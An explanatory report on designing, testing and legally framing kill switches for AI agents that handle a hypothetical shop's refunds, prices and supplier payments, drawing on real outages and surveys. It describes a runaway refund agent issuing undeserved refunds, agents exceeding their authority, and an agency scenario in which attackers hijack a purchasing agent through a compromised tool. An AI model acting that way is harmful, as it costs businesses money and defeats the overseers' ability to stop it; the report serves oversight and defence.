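An instant payment leaves almost no time to intervene. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, notes that euro instant payments must be completed within ten seconds and that the rules now allow only one recall for each. Payment Expert (2026) reports that banks in the euro area have had to let customers send these payments since October 2025, and that the scheme no longer caps their size.

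Britain's Faster Payments are just as hard to stop. Ulster Bank's *Can I recall or cancel a duplicate Faster Payment?* tells customers to ask the recipient for the money. In *DRN 4886556*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision on a complaint against the bank Halifax, the ombudsman found that even an immediate call from the customer could not have stopped the payment. The sending bank must contact the recipient's bank within two working days of hearing about a mistake, and the process allows 20 working days for recovery. *Credit payment recovery*, from the British bank Griffin, sets the minimum at £25 and warns that recovery isn't guaranteed.

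An instant payment may not reach the supplier immediately. *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025), from the operator of Faster Payments, explains that the system accepts some payments before they reach the recipient's account, for instance when a bank is down for maintenance. The money may not arrive until the end of the next business day. If a supplier says the money hasn't arrived, staff should check the payment's status before sending another.

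A stop that takes two minutes is too slow to block a payment that takes ten seconds. The invented shop therefore doesn't let its payments agent send instant payments. The agent adds ordinary transfers to a list that the shop sends to the bank at 4 p.m. each day, so staff have hours to remove one.

### A refund that goes out twice

A customer of the invented shop buys two lamps for $120, and one arrives broken. The refund agent correctly approves a $60 refund. The shop's program sends the refund to the payment provider, which pays it and replies. But the kill switch has just ended the program, so nothing records the reply, and the shop's database still lists the refund as approved but unpaid. When staff restart the program, it finds the refund listed as unpaid and sends it again, so the customer gets $120 for one broken lamp.

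If the order had been for one lamp, the provider would have rejected the second refund, because Stripe doesn't let refunds exceed the original charge. Adyen's *API idempotency* describes the same limit as Adyen's default. The fault therefore shows up only when an order has money left to refund, so a test that uses only single-item orders would miss it.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop's program attaches to a request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that if a second request has the same key, Stripe returns the saved response to the first one and doesn't repeat the operation. If the amount has changed, Stripe returns an error instead.

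This works only if the program can find the old key after a restart. If it makes a new random key for each attempt, the provider treats every attempt as a new refund. The shop should create the key when it approves the refund and save it in the database before sending anything.

The key can also expire. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours on the older version of its interface and 30 days on the newer one, Adyen for at least seven days, and TrueLayer's *Add idempotency to your payments requests* gives 30 days. If a shop on the older Stripe interface stops its refund agent on Friday evening and restarts it on Monday morning, Stripe may have deleted the key, and the retry would then pay the customer twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises against retrying after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one, so staff should look up the refund instead.

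A refund may still go through after the agent receives an error message. Stripe treats the outcome of a server error as unknown, and may later complete the operation while still returning the original error to anyone who retries. If Adyen's record of the keys it uses to detect duplicate requests is unavailable for long, Adyen suggests either waiting or sending requests without keys, and a shop whose kill switch has tripped should wait.

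Idempotency keys don't protect against bad decisions. Each of the runaway agent's 330 refunds would have its own key, so the provider would pay them all.

### Offsetting a payment that has gone through

When the shop can't cancel a transaction, it can try a compensating action, a second transaction that offsets the first. Both transactions stay in the accounts. If it is too late to cancel a refund, Stripe advises charging the customer the same amount again, for example by sending a payment link. The shop needs the customer's agreement for this, and some customers will refuse.

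A shop can reverse a refund most reliably when it controls the account involved. It can cancel unspent store credit on its own, if its promises to the customer allow it, but it can't take money out of a customer's bank account. This is a reason to let an agent give small refunds as store credit when the customer is happy with that.

A compensating action needs its own idempotency key, or another crash could charge the customer twice. People should approve these actions while the agent is off, because some of the refunds it made during the fault were probably owed.

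### Wrong prices that survive in copies

Restoring the last approved price list corrects the shop's own catalogue, but marketplaces, price comparison sites and web caches (stored copies that make pages load faster) may go on showing the wrong price. If a marketplace updates its copy once an hour and sells one $60 lamp a minute at $6, the shop could lose another $3,240 after correcting its catalogue.

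Stripe's *Manage your agentic commerce integration* covers shops that sell through AI shopping agents. The agents use a list of products and prices that the shop uploads. The shop can also provide a live price check, which Stripe calls just before completing a sale. If the shop's system doesn't answer within four seconds, Stripe completes the sale at the uploaded price. An engineer who takes the shop's catalogue system offline to repair it could therefore leave a wrong uploaded price in use.

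Unlike the price check, which fails open, Stripe's optional order approval check declines the sale if it gets no answer within four seconds. The request includes the unit price, so the shop can compare it with the last approved price and refuse an order for a lamp mispriced at $6.

In the invented shop, staff first mark the affected products as out of stock everywhere. They restore the approved price list, leaving out any sale prices that have since ended, and send it to each marketplace. Then they check the prices of a few products everywhere they are sold before making the affected products available again. Stripe can export its copy of the list for comparison, but an update may take 15 minutes to appear there. The website should also recalculate the prices of items already in customers' baskets.

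### Must the shop honour a wrong price?

In English law, a price on a website is normally an invitation to buy, and the customer's order is the offer. The contract doesn't exist until the shop accepts the order, and many shops' terms say they accept when they dispatch the goods. A shop with such terms can usually cancel an order for a $6 lamp that is still in the warehouse.

Once there is a contract, a mistaken price generally binds the seller unless the buyer knew or must have known about the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller meant to offer hare skins at a price per piece but quoted the same price per pound, which made them about two thirds cheaper. The court refused to enforce the sale because the buyer must have realised the offer was a mistake.

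Singapore's courts applied similar reasoning to an online shop in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*. The shop had listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and its system automatically confirmed the orders. Six buyers who had ordered 1,606 printers lost their case in 2004 and their appeal in 2005, because they knew the price was wrong.

A buyer's knowledge is harder to establish when the buyer is a program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found that the programmer had not known of the other side's mistake, and let the trades stand. A shop that mistakenly sells a lamp for $6 to an AI shopping agent could have the same difficulty showing that the buyer knew the price was wrong.

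The invented shop would therefore have a strong case for cancelling orders for lamps at $6 but a weak one at $51, which looks like an ordinary sale price. It should honour the $51 orders once it has accepted them, and probably before then too, because cancelling them would save $9 a lamp but annoy customers.

In either case, when the pricing role stops, the shop should also delay dispatch of any orders placed at suspect prices. If it captures card payments only at dispatch, it can release the customer's money by cancelling the authorisation. Stripe captures payments immediately by default, so a shop that uses it has to change that setting in advance.

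### What each role should do while stopped

Every role needs a safe state, an arrangement that the shop can keep up for hours or days without the agent.

| Role | Safe state | What people do | Main cost of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Requests wait in a queue for staff | Answer every customer, and pay clear cases by hand | Staff time, annoyed customers and disputes |
| Pricing | The last approved prices stay in force | Enter urgent changes, and check orders at suspect prices | Outdated prices, especially when costs rise |
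| Payments | Approved invoices wait | Pay urgent ones on the bank's website | Late fees, lost discounts and delayed deliveries |

A small invoice can be more urgent than a large one. If the delivery company stops collecting parcels because a $300 bill is overdue, the shop could lose its gross profit of $1,800 an hour, while a $20,000 invoice due next week can wait. The shop should keep a list of the suppliers it can't do without. Staff should also mark each bill they pay by hand so that the agent doesn't pay it again.

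A delayed refund can end up being paid twice, because a customer who gets no reply may ask the bank to take the money back. Stripe warns that with bank debits, a customer can receive both the refund and the disputed amount if the shop issues the refund while the bank is handling the dispute. Staff should check for disputes before they release a delayed refund.

Stopping refunds for a day costs $4,800, using the earlier estimate of $200 an hour in staff time and goodwill. The runaway agent loses that much in under three minutes. But the agent that gives four undeserved refunds an hour loses only $240 an hour, so a long stop would cost nearly as much as letting the fault continue. For a fault that slow, the shop may do better to keep the agent running and have staff approve its refunds.

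### Restarting in order

Before anyone changes or restarts anything, staff should save the agent's conversations and tool calls, the gate's log, the idempotency keys and the current prices, because a restart can overwrite some of these. Staff should also check for scheduled jobs that are still active.

Next, staff compare the shop's records with those of the provider and the bank. Suppose the shop's database shows 305 of the runaway agent's 330 refunds as confirmed and 25 as sent but unconfirmed, but the provider's list shows that all 330 went through. If ten of those 25 were on orders with at least $60 left to refund, a program that resent them without checking would have paid out another $600. The comparison isn't quite finished that day, because Stripe can take up to 30 days to return the money from a failed refund.

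An engineer should repair the agent only after this is done. A good test is to give it the saved requests again with the refund tool disconnected and see what it approves. If nobody can find the cause, the shop can give the agent a narrower job or keep a person in charge of approvals.

After a manager and an engineer agree to the restart, the agent gets back only part of its authority. The invented shop starts one copy of the refund agent with a cap of $60, and an employee checks each decision before any money moves. If the first 60 decisions are all correct, the shop can raise the cap and check fewer of them. An agent that got 5% of decisions wrong would pass that test only about one time in 20.

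The last step is to clear the backlog. Suppose 60 requests are still waiting and the agent would approve 48 of them. If it receives them all at once, it will trip the trigger set at 25 refunds in ten minutes. A sudden release can also overload the systems behind the agent, as happened during Google's recovery from an outage in June 2025.

Releasing six old requests every ten minutes clears the queue in 100 minutes. Together with new requests, this produces about seven refunds per window, well below the limit of 25. But refunds would be running at more than three times their normal rate, so the slower CUSUM test, in its basic version with a threshold of 16, would still trip in under an hour. The shop should therefore label the old requests and count them separately, with a limit of one refund per request, and leave both triggers at their usual settings for new requests. Staff must first remove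 every request they have already settled by hand, because a refund made on the provider's website doesn't carry the agent's idempotency key.

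## How is a kill switch tested before launch?

A kill switch that has worked for years can still fail the first time someone uses it in a new way. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used one on its own network on 5 December 2025 and caused a 25-minute outage.

### A switch that broke the network

Cloudflare (2025) explains that, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability, its engineers were changing its firewall to inspect more of each web request. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned off its rules with a kill switch meant for misbehaving rules. They followed the written procedure, and staff had used the switch in several earlier incidents.

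The tool depended on an "execute" rule, which makes the software evaluate a second set of rules. Nobody had ever applied the switch to this type of rule. The software correctly skipped the second set, but a later step still tried to read its results, which didn't exist, and produced an error. The fault had been in the code for many years.

The order went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within about a minute. The affected customers' sites, which account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, returned errors for nearly every request. Automated alerts arrived at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later.

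The earlier successes did not reveal the problem because they all involved other types of rule. In the invented shop, if the policy gate handles the refund tool and the store credit tool differently, ten successful stops of the refund tool are little evidence that the store credit tool will stop too.

Michael Ferranti of Unleash, which sells software for switching features on and off, argues in *Securing AI agents starts with a kill switch you control* (2026) that the state a switch falls back to is "tested by definition", because it was running before the new agent. That is true only if the switch restores exactly what was there before. Cloudflare's switch produced a combination that had never run, an "execute" rule without its results. A shop that falls back on staff may have a similar problem if nobody has processed refunds by hand since it changed payment provider.

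### A red button that took 40 minutes

Google had already prepared a kill switch for the feature that failed on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, includes Google's full report. Ventrata is a Google customer whose online checkout and payments had trouble that day.

The failure was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May, Google added a feature with extra quota checks. It installed the code one region at a time, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the installation. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly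 in every region.

Google had built a "red button" to turn the feature off. Engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. But the button wasn't ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the incident began, and the rollout wasn't finished until about 40 minutes after it began. In the invented shop, the runaway refund agent cost $72,000 in 40 minutes.

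Pressing the button didn't end the outage everywhere. In the larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all depended on. Google had not given them randomised exponential backoff, which makes a program wait longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that thousands of copies don't retry together. Engineers had to limit how fast the copies restarted and send some of the load to other databases. The worst-hit region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. In a shorter, earlier report, Google (2025) says the whole incident lasted three hours and the other regions recovered after about two.

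A shop has to test how long its kill switch takes to work and whether its systems can handle the restart.

### Eight tests in order

The invented shop runs these tests before its agents handle real money. The early tests take little effort and catch problems that would waste time in the later ones.

| Test | What the shop measures | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a year of past refunds, prices and payments | False trips by each trigger | Five or fewer for the trigger set at 25 refunds in ten minutes |
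| Inject faults in a test environment | Which rule responds, and what gets through first | Each fault sets off the rule meant for it; the runaway agent issues at most 30 refunds |
| Trip every switch while the agents are busy | Time from the order to the last action that reaches the provider or catalogue | 30 seconds or less, and nothing outside the chosen level stops |
| Cut the connection to the switch | Actions the gate allows after its last successful reading of the stop flag | None after 15 seconds |
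| Reconcile in-flight actions | Differences between the shop's records and the provider's | Staff explain every difference within an hour, and no customer gets paid twice |
| Restart | Duplicate actions, false trips and load on the database | No duplicates or false trips, and the database keeps answering normally |
| Repeat with the staff who will be on duty | Time from the alert to a confirmed stop | Three minutes or less on every shift |
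| Launch with small limits | Time for a stop with real money | The same 30 seconds as in the test environment |

Past data can test a trigger fairly only if the shop didn't use the same data to choose its threshold. The shop could set thresholds on one year's records and replay the next year's. The pass condition should also allow for chance. With clustered refunds, the trigger set at 25 should trip falsely about twice a year. If the shop allowed at most two false trips in the replayed year, it would reject a sound trigger about a third of the time, while a limit of five would reject one about 2% of the time.

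When injecting faults, testers should first switch off the other protections. Otherwise, a working rate limit can hide a broken trigger, because a runaway agent does little damage if the gate lets through only one refund a minute. With the rate limit off, the agent reaches 25 refunds in 50 seconds and issues about five more in the ten seconds before the gate blocks it. Testers then switch everything back on and repeat the test to check whether any protections interfere with each other.

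For credentials, testers let a key expire, which should pause only the calls that use it. They also have an agent try another role's tool five times, which should stop that agent. For prices, they try $6 for the $60 lamp and two successive cuts of 10%, and the gate should refuse the $6 price and the second cut. They then try a 5% cut across the whole catalogue, and the gate should stop the pricing role partway through. Testers also check each limit at its edge. For example, the gate should allow a refund of $200.00 but refuse one of $200.01.

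Some injected faults should not trip any trigger, such as four undeserved refunds an hour among the usual 12. These test whether staff recognise a bad refund when they check it. If staff check one approval in ten at random, they will see the first bad one after about two and a half hours on average, when the shop has lost about $600.

Because of what happened to Cloudflare, the shop lists everything it can switch off. It has 17 stops to test: seven action types (refunds, store credit, discount codes, free replacements, price cuts, price rises and supplier payments), six agents, three roles and the global switch. Testers take the time of the last action from the payment provider or the catalogue, since the gate can't record a refund that bypassed it. They watch for at least an hour, because a token may stay valid that long, and continue until any scheduled jobs should have run. They also check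 what other programs receive after a stop. Arthur's *The Kill Switch* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, recommends that a stopped refund agent decline clearly and send the request to a person, because a call that hangs can spread the failure to other systems.

Cutting the connection should make the gate refuse refunds. Cloudflare and Google responded to their outages by making more of their systems fail open, which suits a website that has to keep serving pages. A refund gate that copies their designs will fail this test because it will keep allowing refunds. Testers should also try restoring the stop flag's database from the previous night's backup. The backup may contain the value "run", so a routine repair could restart an agent that somebody stopped that morning.

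Testers check reconciliation by stopping the refund program at three points: just before it sends a refund, after it sends one but before the provider replies, and after the reply but before it saves the result. They use orders with several items, since a one-item order can hide a double refund. The restart test then uses the real number of agents and a full backlog, because Google's trouble came from many copies starting together. Nothing should start until two people have approved it. Arthur also recommends recreating the original failure, checking the repair against a saved set of earlier cases, and watching error rates return to normal before closing the incident.

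Supervisors on the night and weekend shifts should take the staff test, using only the written instructions. The people who built the switch shouldn't take it, because they already know where everything is. One of the alerts should come from a simulated product recall, which doesn't require stopping the agent. A supervisor who stops it anyway still passes, because an unnecessary stop costs much less than a missed one.

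At launch, the refund agent may approve up to $60 at a time and $600 a day. Staff handle all other refunds. If these limits hold, the shop can lose no more than $600 a day through this agent, even if the kill switch fails completely. The pricing agent starts with 20 products, and an employee releases each of the payments agent's transfers. The shop relaxes these restrictions only after the switch has stopped each agent in live operation.

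### Instructions that go down with the system

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes guidance for companies that run agents, called the Agentic AI Lens. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, one part of it, describes five levels of maturity:

| Level | How the company prepares for a failed agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Whoever notices a failure first deals with it, and nobody has written down what to do |
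| 2. Emerging | The most important processes have basic fallbacks and some emergency procedures |
| 3. Defined | Automatic cutoffs cover every outside system the agents depend on, and staff talk through the emergency procedures |
| 4. Proactive | The company sets recovery times for each type of failure, injects faults regularly, and carries out emergency drills from start to finish in a test environment |
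| 5. Optimized | Agents recover by themselves, and the company measures its readiness continuously through drills |

A company can reach level 3 without ever having carried out its emergency procedures, so level 4 is the lowest that makes sense for a business whose agents move money. However, the levels describe practices, and AWS gives no evidence that companies at level 4 lose less. AWS also presents its own products as the way to reach several levels.

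Level 5 also needs care. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests that after an automatic cutoff, the software could test every 30 seconds whether it can reconnect. This works well when a model provider is briefly down, but a kill switch built from the same mechanism would try to restart a faulty refund agent 120 times an hour.

AWS lists several common faults. Companies test each recovery mechanism separately but never all together, or they file reports after incidents and change nothing. The most dangerous fault, according to AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, is keeping runbooks (step-by-step instructions for emergencies) in a system that depends on the agents or their infrastructure, because staff then can't read them during an outage.

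An outage can also disable the tools needed to respond to it. In June 2025, Google posted its first notice about an hour into an outage because its status page was down too, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google's cloud. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could also lock out the engineers trying to fix it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that only a handful of people could use the company's emergency access before its outages. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services and, on 7 April 2026, held a drill with more than 200 staff.

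The invented shop keeps its runbook on paper at the supervisor's desk and on each supervisor's phone. AWS recommends that a runbook include the conditions for using it, the manual steps, the credentials staff will need, main and backup contacts, how long the work should take, and when to switch back to the agents. Passwords shouldn't be on the paper copy, so the shop keeps them in a sealed envelope in its safe.

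One of AWS's sample conditions for switching to manual work is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. The runaway refund agent would never meet that condition, because its refunds all succeed.

### What 30 successful drills prove

Suppose the switch works in 30 drills out of 30. If it really fails in a share *p* of emergencies, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the drills fail to rule out at 95% confidence:

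**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Successful drills in a row | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A switch that fails almost one time in ten would still get through 30 drills without a failure about 5% of the time. If the switch fails one of the 30 drills, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, rises to about 15%. When there are no failures, engineers often estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of drills.

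AWS recommends two full drills a year, so a company would need 15 years to complete 30. A script that trips the switch every two minutes in the test environment completes 300 trips in ten hours, but it tests only the switch itself, not whether a supervisor can find the right button.

The formula also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. Suppose the switch always fails when the stop flag's database is down, and the database is down in one emergency out of ten. The shop could run 300 drills with the database running, see no failures, and conclude that the switch fails at most 1% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. A single drill with the database disconnected would have exposed the fault.

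Google had a failure of this kind at a British data centre on 20 October 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). The site had two power feeds and emergency generators. A quarterly load test six days earlier had found problems, and staff had disconnected one feed for repairs. Then a fault cut the other. The controller's sensor was on the far side of the open circuit breaker, where the disconnected feed was still live, so the controller registered a healthy supply and did not start the generators. The batteries ran out, and the disruption lasted just over six hours. Load tests with both feeds connected could not have revealed this fault.

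The backup controller didn't help because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors. The same false reading blocked staff when they tried to switch the power over remotely. Afterwards, Google tested the automatic start with a real power cut and required staff at the site to practise the updated emergency procedure twice a shift.

Software faults tend to recur under the same conditions, so a shop learns more from 30 different drills than from 30 identical ones. The invented shop varies the load, the time of day, the person, the level of the switch and which other system is down. Repeating the same drill still helps find faults that depend on timing, such as a refund sent at the same instant as the stop.

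A second way to stop the agent is often worth more than hundreds of extra drills. If the policy gate and the provider's key each failed in 9.5% of emergencies, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail in about 0.9%. But if staff log in to both through the same account system, the failures are related, and the figure could be close to 9.5%.

### Do live drills do more harm than good?

Testing a kill switch on a working business can disrupt it. Cloudflare's outage was in effect a live test of its switch, on everyone at once and when there was no emergency. AWS recommends running both drills and injected faults outside production, away from the systems that serve real customers.

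Small live drills are still cheap for the invented shop. Stopping refunds for five minutes costs about $17 in staff time and goodwill. If there is also a 5% chance that the drill goes wrong and refunds stay off for a day, at a cost of $4,800, the expected cost is about $257 a drill, or $514 for two a year. Suppose the runaway fault occurs once a year and costs $72,000 when the switch fails. The drills would then break even by cutting the chance of that failure by about 0.7 percentage points. Thirty successes in the test environment are too few to rule out a failure chance that large.

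The calculation gives a different result for the global switch because a needless stop costs $5,000. The shop tests that switch in the test environment and then once live, during planned maintenance when the agents are due to stop anyway.

Live drills should start small. The shop first stops one of its four refund agents on a quiet morning, with an engineer ready to restore it, and only later stops all four. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if its monitoring detects trouble. The shop can likewise install changes to the switch's code for one agent first. The stop order itself still has to reach every agent in the role at once, because a gradual stop would leave some of the faulty agents issuing refunds.

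A test environment can't replace live drills because it always differs from the real one. Cloudflare's fault existed only in the older version of its proxy, the software that handles web requests. The newer version ran the same kill switch without an error, so a test on that version alone would have passed. Google rolled out its new code to every region without trouble because no region yet had a policy that would run it. A test environment therefore needs the same software versions, settings and kinds of data as the live shop, including odd or incomplete records.

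Payments are especially hard to imitate, because no money moves in a test account. The shop can make the test more realistic by having an employee buy two cheap items with a company card and ask the live refund agent to refund one. Staff stop the agent halfway through the refund, then check the bank statement to see where the money went. If something goes wrong, the error involves only a few dollars moving between the shop's own accounts.

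### When to test again

Knight Capital moved a counter in its trading program in 2005 without retesting the old feature that relied on it, and paid for that seven years later. For the invented shop, these changes call for new tests:

| Change | What the shop repeats before restoring full limits |
|---|---|
| A new language model or new instructions | Injected faults, and stopping a busy agent |
| A new tool or permission | The same, plus a stop for the new type of action and a check of in-flight actions |
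| New code or settings in the gate, the stop flag or the tokens | Everything except the replay of past data |
| A new payment provider, or a new version of its interface | Stopping busy agents, reconciliation and restart |
| New thresholds, or a large change in sales | Replay of past data, and injected faults |
| A new supervisor | The staff test |
| A temporary arrangement, such as a repair or a borrowed server | Stopping one busy agent, and cutting the connection |

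The last row is the easiest to skip because people expect things to be back to normal soon, but Google's data centre was in a temporary arrangement when the power failed.

A model supplier can update its model, or a payment provider its interface, without anyone in the shop noticing, so a small automatic test every night helps. The shop runs a dummy agent whose only tool records a line of text, trips the agent's kill switch at 3 a.m. and checks that the lines stop. This wouldn't show that a refund can be stopped at the provider, but it would reveal within a day if the gate had stopped reading the flag.

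Tests also go out of date. AWS notes that companies often write their failure tests once and never revisit them, while the agents' behaviour changes. It recommends talking through the runbook every quarter. That review is a good time to add tests for any new tool or supplier. Companies should also write a test for every real incident.

### How many companies test their switches?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for companies whose agents handle refunds, prices or payments. The closest evidence comes from two surveys of AI in general, both run by organisations that sell something related to the problem.

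ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 of them. ISACA (2026) found that 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, an article on the same poll, adds that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. Nigro (2026), in *The Readiness Gap*, puts the share that has tested a controlled shutdown process at 12%. Nigro is on ISACA's board, and ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI security.

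Nigro writes that 56% of organisations can't say how long a halt would take, but the figure comes from individuals, some of whom may work for the same company. An auditor who doesn't know may have a colleague who does. The result is worrying even so, because an employee who has to ask a colleague during an emergency loses time.

Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals. Its report, *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026), leads with the claim that 79% of organisations lack a tested kill switch. However, that figure is everyone except the 21% who said they had deployed a kill switch, so it doesn't show how many have tested one. In response to a separate question about testing, 23% of organisations with AI in production said they had never tested their AI shutdown process from start to finish.

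The two surveys are hard to reconcile. If 23% of companies with AI in production have never run a full test, as many as 77% may have run at least one, which is several times ISACA's 12%. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions, since a company that ran one test years ago would not count as "never" in Kiteworks' survey. Neither survey's published results include how many of the tests succeeded.

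## What do laws and official guidance require?

A shop that has never tested its kill switch is probably not breaking any law written for AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. The best known, in the EU's AI Act, normally doesn't cover agents that handle refunds, prices and supplier payments. Older law on payments and contracts applies to these agents, but it mostly determines who bears a loss and doesn't require a kill switch.

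For the invented shop, the position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Rule | Status | Does it cover the shop's agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requirement in the EU AI Act | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Normally not |
| American law on bank payment orders | In force | The payments agent |
| Visa's rules on agent payments | Binding through contracts | No, but they cover shopping agents that buy from the shop |
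| Allied guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Voluntary | All three agents |
| British interim advice, August 2026 | Voluntary | All three, because they act with little human approval |
| American practices for AI control incidents, October 2026 | Voluntary | Possibly, although developers and evaluators are the main audience |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US Congress | Not unless Congress passes it in a form that includes shops |

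### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to build it so that the people overseeing it can halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. A refund agent that stops after sending a refund but before recording it is not in a safe state, so cutting the power may not be enough.

Under Article 26, a business that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if the business has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A shop that was losing only its own money, even at $1,800 a minute, would have no such duty.

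An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It may be part of a product that needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which includes hiring staff, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Annex III does not list refunding customers, repricing goods or paying invoices, however much money is involved.

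A small change in an agent's job can put it on Annex III's list of high-risk uses. If the invented shop offered payment in instalments, letting the refund agent judge which customers were creditworthy would be high-risk. Letting the payments agent decide which warehouse staff earned a bonus would very probably be high-risk too. The shop should therefore check Annex III whenever it gives an agent a new kind of decision.

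The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Businesses will still have to work out much of the detail themselves because, as Perez points out, the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more specific, but they apply only to trading firms.

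Stopping an agent doesn't suspend the shop's other legal duties. EU consumer law generally gives an online shop 14 days to repay a customer who withdraws from a purchase, although the shop can wait until it has the goods or proof that the customer has sent them. If the refund agent is off for two weeks, staff have to issue refunds by hand to meet those deadlines.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority?

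In the United States, a shop generally remains responsible for its agent's payments until it notifies its bank, and tripping the shop's own kill switch doesn't notify the bank.

Suppose a less cautious shop lets its payments agent send orders straight to the bank. At 2:00 staff block the agent at the policy gate, but it still has the bank key and can bypass the gate. They notify the bank at 3:00. The shop probably bears the loss from a wrong $5,000 order that the bank accepted at 2:30, but it has a good case for making the bank bear the loss from another accepted at 4:00. The outcome for an order accepted at 3:01 is less certain, because the law gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act on a notice.

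That law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Under Article 4A, a bank that wants to hold a customer to an unauthorised order must show that it followed the agreed security procedure and any written restriction from the customer, such as a maximum of $25,000 a day. However, the bank can ignore a restriction that conflicts with its written agreement with the customer, so the limit should go into that agreement. The shop should also check that its bank allows it to use an agent, since Goodwin notes that banks can restrict or forbid the use of their credentials for agent payments.

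No statute settles a dispute with the company that supplied the agent, and according to Goodwin the outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The booking follows every instruction, but the user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. Similarly, a shop might tell an agent to refund damaged lamps and then find that it has refunded lamps that customers broke themselves. A written limit of $200 per refund would leave much less to argue about.

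Goodwin advises companies that provide agent payments to let users withdraw an agent's authority easily, and to make the withdrawal take effect before the next transaction. This is hard to do with a fast agent. In the invented shop, the gate could let through two or three of the runaway agent's refunds before it reads a new stop order.

If a shop's agent promises a refund and a kill switch then blocks it, the shop may still owe the money, and it can't easily avoid paying by arguing that the agent had no authority to make the promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. Courts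 elsewhere don't have to follow that decision.

### Card networks and other people's agents

The invented shop may also sell to agents that its customers use. If a consumer in the United States gives an agent the means to pay from a bank account, federal rules treat the agent's payments as authorised even when they go beyond what the consumer intended. A credit card payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but consumers can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some consumers to do this when they just dislike what their agent bought. The seller usually bears the loss, and if it has many disputes, it risks penalties or losing its card processing.

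A company that offers agent payments must register with Visa, enforce users' limits, verify the user's instruction and keep records of each transaction. Goodwin says Visa and Mastercard both aim to slow adoption, make users define what they delegate and keep transactions secure.

These duties apply to companies that provide shopping agents, not to a shop that runs its own refund or pricing agent. Following the network's rules protects a provider mainly from the network's fines, and customers can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority. The records may be the most useful part of the rules for the invented shop. If a customer denies authorising an agent to buy six lamps, the provider should have a record of the instruction under Visa's rules. Goodwin adds that large sellers can use their contracts to shift the risk of such disputes to the provider, but smaller ones seldom have the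 bargaining power.

### Guidance that fits a shop

The guidance closest to the invented shop's situation comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. They published it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Two of its example scenarios involve the kinds of agent the shop runs.

In one example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. In the other example, a customer support agent relies on stored permissions instead of checking each request. An attacker gets in through a scheduling component and moves on to the agents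 that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies recommend checking every request at a central point, as a policy gate does. By default, an agent should stop and pass the matter to a person when it is uncertain. Agents should not be able to edit logs or change their own permissions, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval. Under the guidance, each organisation chooses how fast a stop must work and which signals should trigger it.

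I would be wary of the recommendation to let several agents approve moderately risky actions together. If they run on the same model, as the two agents in Anthropic's office shop did, they may approve a bad refund nearly as easily as one agent would.

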